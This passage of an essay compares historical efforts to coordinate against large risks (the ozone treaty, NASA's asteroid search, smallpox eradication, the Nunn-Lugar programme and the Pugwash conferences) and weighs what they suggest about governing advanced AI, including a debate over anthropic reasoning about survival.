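Rich and poor countries share control of the Multilateral Fund, whose committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). The Fund's three-year budget rose from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26, by its own figures. It had paid out about $3.9 billion by 2025, according to its report *Pioneering environmental change*. Its current three-year budget is slightly less than Coefficient Giving expected to grant for AI in 2026 alone, so a shortage of money can hardly explain why AI safety has not had the same success.

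A senior UN environment official quoted by CSR Egypt says that countries have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-destroying substances and that Antarctic ozone should recover by around 2066. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. One advantage of this treaty is that anyone with the right instruments can detect cheating in the air. A newer concern is HCFCs, the milder chemicals that replaced many CFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) finds that developing countries are ahead of schedule in phasing them out, but also that recorded production has exceeded recorded use every year since 2014.

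Industry resisted at first. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed limits for years, then accepted an international limit in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and with a good research laboratory it could expect to sell the more expensive substitutes. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, also had little reason to wait for others. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would bring Americans benefits of about $1.4 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country made them.

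### The search for asteroids

Asteroid detection threatens no industry, yet it has progressed more slowly than Congress ordered. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In 1994, the year fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, Congress asked NASA to look for asteroids more than a kilometre wide. NASA opened an office for the search four years later, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG Report*, a copy of a 2014 official audit. By about 2011 astronomers had found about 90 per cent of these asteroids.

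A 2005 law extended the search to objects at least 140 metres wide, which could destroy a city, and required NASA to find 90 per cent of them by 2020. The programme had a responsible agency, a numerical target and a deadline, but its budget was only $4 million in 2009. Although the budget reached $40 million by 2014, NASA missed the deadline. It had found about 45 per cent of the objects by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* estimates that the search would take another 30 years at the current rate.

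NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects the heat of dark asteroids, should speed this up. For 2023, NASA expected to need $174 million for the telescope but provided $90 million. Delays caused by unsteady funding helped raise the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the launch deadline to June 2028. JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date.

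The NASA Office of Inspector General also found that only one full-time civil servant was overseeing the planetary defence office in May 2025. The office belongs to a division that mainly explores the solar system and whose scientists have tended to value discovery over practical protection. Six in ten Americans told pollsters that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, so public opinion was not the obstacle.

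In September 2022 NASA tested a way to push an asteroid off course by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by about half an hour, which shows that a collision can move such an object. The test did not leave a second spacecraft ready to launch.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system in 2025. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth, and astronomers soon calculated a small chance that it would strike in December 2032. On 27 January the chance passed 1 per cent, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. On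 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at one in 26,000.

It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then fall sharply. Suppose an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line 100 Earth diameters long, and Earth is on that line. The chance of a collision is about 1 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 32 Earth diameters and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Once the line no longer touches Earth, the chance falls to almost zero.

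*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), by an American air force officer on assignment to NASA, reports that at least 63 observatories and other instruments published more than 500 observations of the asteroid. The work continued while wildfires destroyed the homes of 150 staff at the NASA laboratory that calculates orbits. Members of the observing network had agreed in advance to issue a warning for any object larger than about ten metres with more than a 1 per cent chance of impact. Nobody therefore had to risk looking foolish by deciding that it was time to worry, a risk Yudkowsky expected to be a problem with AI.

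The network was good at finding out whether there was a danger but less ready to act on one. In The News International's *Earth is defenseless against city-killer asteroids*, the planetary scientist Nancy Chabot says that nobody could have deflected the asteroid 2024 YR4 at short notice and that she does not see the necessary investment.

### Smallpox

Doctors had a smallpox vaccine from 1796, but a worldwide programme to eradicate the disease began only in 1959, after a proposal by the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov. The programme had little money and few staff for its first seven years. In 1966 the World Health Organization's members voted by a margin of two to spend $2.4 million a year on a more serious attempt.

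The American epidemiologist Donald Henderson took charge of the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication programme in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. He later wrote that the organisation's director had expected the programme to fail and had wanted an American to take the blame. Henderson's headquarters staff was tiny, but it worked with health ministries that employed tens of thousands of people.

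The smallpox campaign also changed its method. Vaccinating nearly everyone in a crowded country is slow and still leaves gaps. In late 1966 William Foege and his colleagues in eastern Nigeria ran short of vaccine, so they looked for patients and vaccinated the people around them, which stopped the outbreak. Smallpox suited this method because it spread fairly slowly, produced an unmistakable rash and had no animal host. Field workers could count cases each week and see where the programme was failing.

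The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The eradication programme had cost about $300 million since 1967, with about a third coming from international donors. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to protect its own population from smallpox, and it could stop only when even the country Barrett would call the weakest contributor had eliminated the disease. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine during the Cold War.

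### Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991

Congress acted much faster when the Soviet Union began to break up. After the failed coup of August 1991, American officials feared that weapons, nuclear material and unpaid scientists might end up in the wrong hands. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion from the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, but the plan failed because legislators feared voters would resent it.

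Nunn then worked with the Republican senator Richard Lugar on a narrower bill. Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard had just finished a study of what could happen to the weapons, with money from the Carnegie Corporation. They had prepared it before most politicians wanted such an analysis, and Carter briefed senators on it. In late November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon use up to $400 million to help secure and destroy the weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in December, four months after the coup.

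The law produced little work at first. It let the Pentagon move money from other programmes, whose managers resisted, and the two governments had to negotiate contracts and access to secret sites. By early 1994 officials had committed only a small part of the money. After that, the programme received roughly $400 million in most years. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had transferred all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. By 2013 the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles. A related centre in Moscow paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

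Russia would have eliminated some of these weapons anyway, because it had promised cuts in a treaty and could not afford to maintain them all. American money probably affected the speed and safety of the work more than the number of weapons eliminated. The arrangement also depended on Russian consent, and Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security the following year.

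### Scientists who organised themselves

Some organised work has gone ahead without a government in charge. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957, 22 scientists, including some from both sides of the Cold War, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Russell favoured a world government, but the Pugwash conferences that followed were loosely organised. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how national groups chose their own methods and raised their own money.

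Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and its supporters often credit it with a part in several arms treaties. The evidence that it spread ideas is stronger than the evidence that it helped bring about treaties. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal secret underground nuclear tests. Within months the idea had reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who offered to accept a few of these "black boxes" in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so it did not need the boxes.

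The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that such meetings also helped persuade Soviet officials that missile defences would intensify the arms race. The Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting those defences in 1972. Cost and the prospect of a rival American system also gave it reasons to sign, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed. They could carry ideas between governments that distrusted each other, but they had no authority over weapons.

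Biologists had more control over the danger their work posed. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and as far as anyone can tell, their colleagues complied. The next year about 150 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, which became the basis of much official regulation. Sundaram notes that the meeting left biological warfare off its agenda. Biologists could agree on careful laboratory work more easily than they could have limited what armies did with the results.

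### What the cases have in common

| | Ozone layer | Asteroid search | Smallpox | Nunn-Lugar | Pugwash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Treaty members and the Fund's committee | NASA | A unit of the World Health Organization | The Pentagon | None |
| Steady money | Yes, from 1991 | Very little before 2010, unsteady since | Small but regular from 1967 | Yes, after a slow start | Varied between countries |
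| Paid careers | In ministries, laboratories and industry | In astronomy and engineering, with few posts in NASA's office | In health services | In the Pentagon, its contractors and Russian institutes | Few, since most members had other jobs |
| Measurable target | Tonnes of chemicals made and used | Share of asteroids found | No remaining cases | Weapons secured or destroyed | None |
| Cost to the main actors | Moderate, and lower once substitutes arrived | Low | Low, with large savings later | Low for the United States, which paid Russia's costs | Mostly time |
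| Opposition | Strong until 1986, then weaker | Competition for NASA's budget | Doubt that it would work | Some in Congress, and later from Russia | Official suspicion |
| Triggering event | Antarctic ozone loss, 1985 | Comet strikes Jupiter, 1994 | None | Soviet coup, 1991 | Hydrogen bomb tests, 1954 |

The four government programmes all had an owner, paid staff, a target that people could count and a cost that those who had to act could afford. A sudden event helped three of them, but the smallpox programme succeeded without one. The asteroid search started with almost no money, so a programme can begin without steady funding. But the search missed its deadline, which suggests that having an owner and a target achieves less when funding is unreliable.

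Work against engineered pandemics comes closest to having the same features. Better detection and faster vaccines cost governments little compared with another Covid, and some targets are easy to count. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But no institution has both responsibility for the problem and authority across borders, because the Pandemic Agreement is not in force and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Deliberate release is also harder to monitor than ozone loss, because CFCs show up in air samples, while a secret weapons laboratory may show no outward sign. Its staff can also change their methods to avoid detection, a problem the smallpox campaign did not face.

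Nuclear weapons already have owners and paid specialists, and they can be counted. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But the number of warheads is a poor measure of the chance of war, and the ministries responsible for keeping warheads safe must also keep them ready to use. The Nunn-Lugar programme mostly dealt with weapons that their owners could no longer afford or had agreed to give up. Governments that still believe their nuclear weapons protect them would see disarmament as a very great loss.

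Advanced AI lacks most of these features. No body has the authority to limit it worldwide, and researchers have no agreed measure of whether a system is safe enough. There are, however, paid careers in reducing its risks, and the incidents of 2026 provided several triggering events. The largest difference from ozone may be how much limits would cost the companies. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell a substitute to the same customers. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue from the technology that would be limited, and neither has a substitute of similar value.

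### How far to trust the comparison

Looking only at successes makes common features seem more important than they are. Suppose governments faced 40 large dangers and organised successfully against ten. All ten successes had a named owner, but so did 27 of the 30 failures. Governments then succeeded against 27 per cent of the dangers with an owner, hardly better than the 25 per cent for all 40. Some shared features will also be coincidental. If each of the seven features in the table appeared at random in half of all cases, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that all four government programmes shared at least one of them.

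Some well-organised campaigns have failed or fallen behind. In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign to eradicate malaria. It had a lead organisation, a clear target, trained staff and far more money than the smallpox programme, but the WHO gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. Mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide and parasites to drugs, and people without symptoms could carry the infection. The polio eradication campaign has had similar advantages since 1988 but missed its original deadline of 2000. Good organisation is not enough when a disease is too hard to eradicate, so the success against smallpox was partly due to the nature of the virus.

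Cheap substitutes complicate the ozone case in a similar way. If companies already had good replacements for CFCs, the treaty might only have confirmed a change that was coming anyway. This is partly true of spray cans, whose makers had other propellants by the 1970s, but much less true of refrigerators. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when it thought regulation was unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. The prospect of a deadline therefore helped create the substitutes, which made stricter deadlines affordable.

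Having a vaccine was not enough to end smallpox either. The vaccine was more than 160 years old when a global eradication programme began, although a freeze-dried version that survived tropical heat arrived only in the 1950s. Cheap technology probably made success possible in both cases, but people still had to organise its use.

Low opposition did not guarantee money or staff. Nobody fought hard against the search for asteroids, and NASA still fell behind. None of the four programmes forced a powerful government or industry to give up something it still regarded as essential, so they are good models for detecting pathogens or securing unwanted weapons but much weaker evidence about how to restrain a technology whose owners want to keep it.

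### Does survival show that humanity coordinates well?

People also disagree about what to learn from catastrophes that never happened. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that when pessimists like him look at the history of nuclear weapons, they notice near misses and reckless decisions, such as the Soviet "dead hand" system for launching missiles after the leadership had died. Optimists, he wrote, notice that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He thought this difference helped explain why optimists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent and pessimists at 40 to 80 per cent.

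Shlegeris admitted that he would have lost a bet in 1945 on whether nuclear war would follow, since he might have given peace a 30 per cent chance. But he thought optimists would have lost many smaller bets, because they would have given perhaps a 5 per cent chance to reckless acts that he considered 30 per cent likely. If an optimist had given peace a 90 per cent chance, the absence of nuclear war would favour the optimist by three to one. But each reckless act that happened would favour Shlegeris by six to one, so a single one would put him ahead.

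Optimists reply that these bets test different things. Reckless acts show that people are careless, but they don't show how often carelessness ends in disaster, which matters more here. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, largely took this side in the comments. He argued that the lack of truly terrible accidents suggests that something prevents them, even if nobody knows what it is. He applied this mainly to accidents, which almost everyone wants to avoid, and less to wars, which some people choose. Optimists also distrust dramatic stories about near misses, because writers have a reason to exaggerate them.

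David Manheim, another commenter, objected that Shlegeris had left out successes. Countries signed treaties to limit their arsenals and accepted inspectors, while South Africa, Libya and several former Soviet republics gave up weapons or weapons programmes. Another reader thought that groups coordinate well at first and then decay. Nunn-Lugar fits that view, since its work stopped when relations with Russia worsened, but the Multilateral Fund has lasted more than three decades and its budget has grown.

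A more basic problem is that if a disaster would have killed everyone, all observers will look back on a past without one, whether they were careful or lucky. Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in the comments, which starts by assuming that humans are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling nuclear weapons.

| Outcome | If humans are competent | If humans are incompetent |
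|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| One person in 20 survives | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 70% |

Everyone survived, which was seven times as likely if humans are competent as if they are incompetent. By ordinary reasoning, this raises the chance of competence from 50 to 87.5 per cent. Some philosophers instead start from the fact that any observer must be a survivor, and ask what a typical survivor would see. About 99 per cent of survivors would find that everyone had lived if humans are competent, and about 91 per cent would if they are incompetent. Because these figures are so close, the chance of competence rises only to about 52 per cent.

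Philosophers still disagree about which method is right, and Finnveden pointed out that the second depends on an arbitrary choice of whom to count as a possible observer. But, as Shah argued, the choice of method matters much less for disasters that most people would survive. If the example instead had a single disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, with a 30 per cent chance if humans are competent and 90 per cent if they are not, the second method would give about 87 per cent, almost the same as ordinary reasoning. Most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, so people can learn much more from having avoided one than from having avoided a danger that would have left nobody.

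The four programmes in the table faced easier conflicts of interest than those over AI, so even a good record would not settle what to expect from AI. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questioned in April whether an agreement on AI was really so hard. She pointed out that the heads of four leading AI companies all said the danger was enormous, and asked what would stop such powerful people from arranging a joint pause and persuading China's leader to join. Five months later the same four men endorsed a slower pace within hours of one another, which suggests that she was right about how easily they could agree in principle. By early December they had still not agreed on a limit that would bind all four companies.
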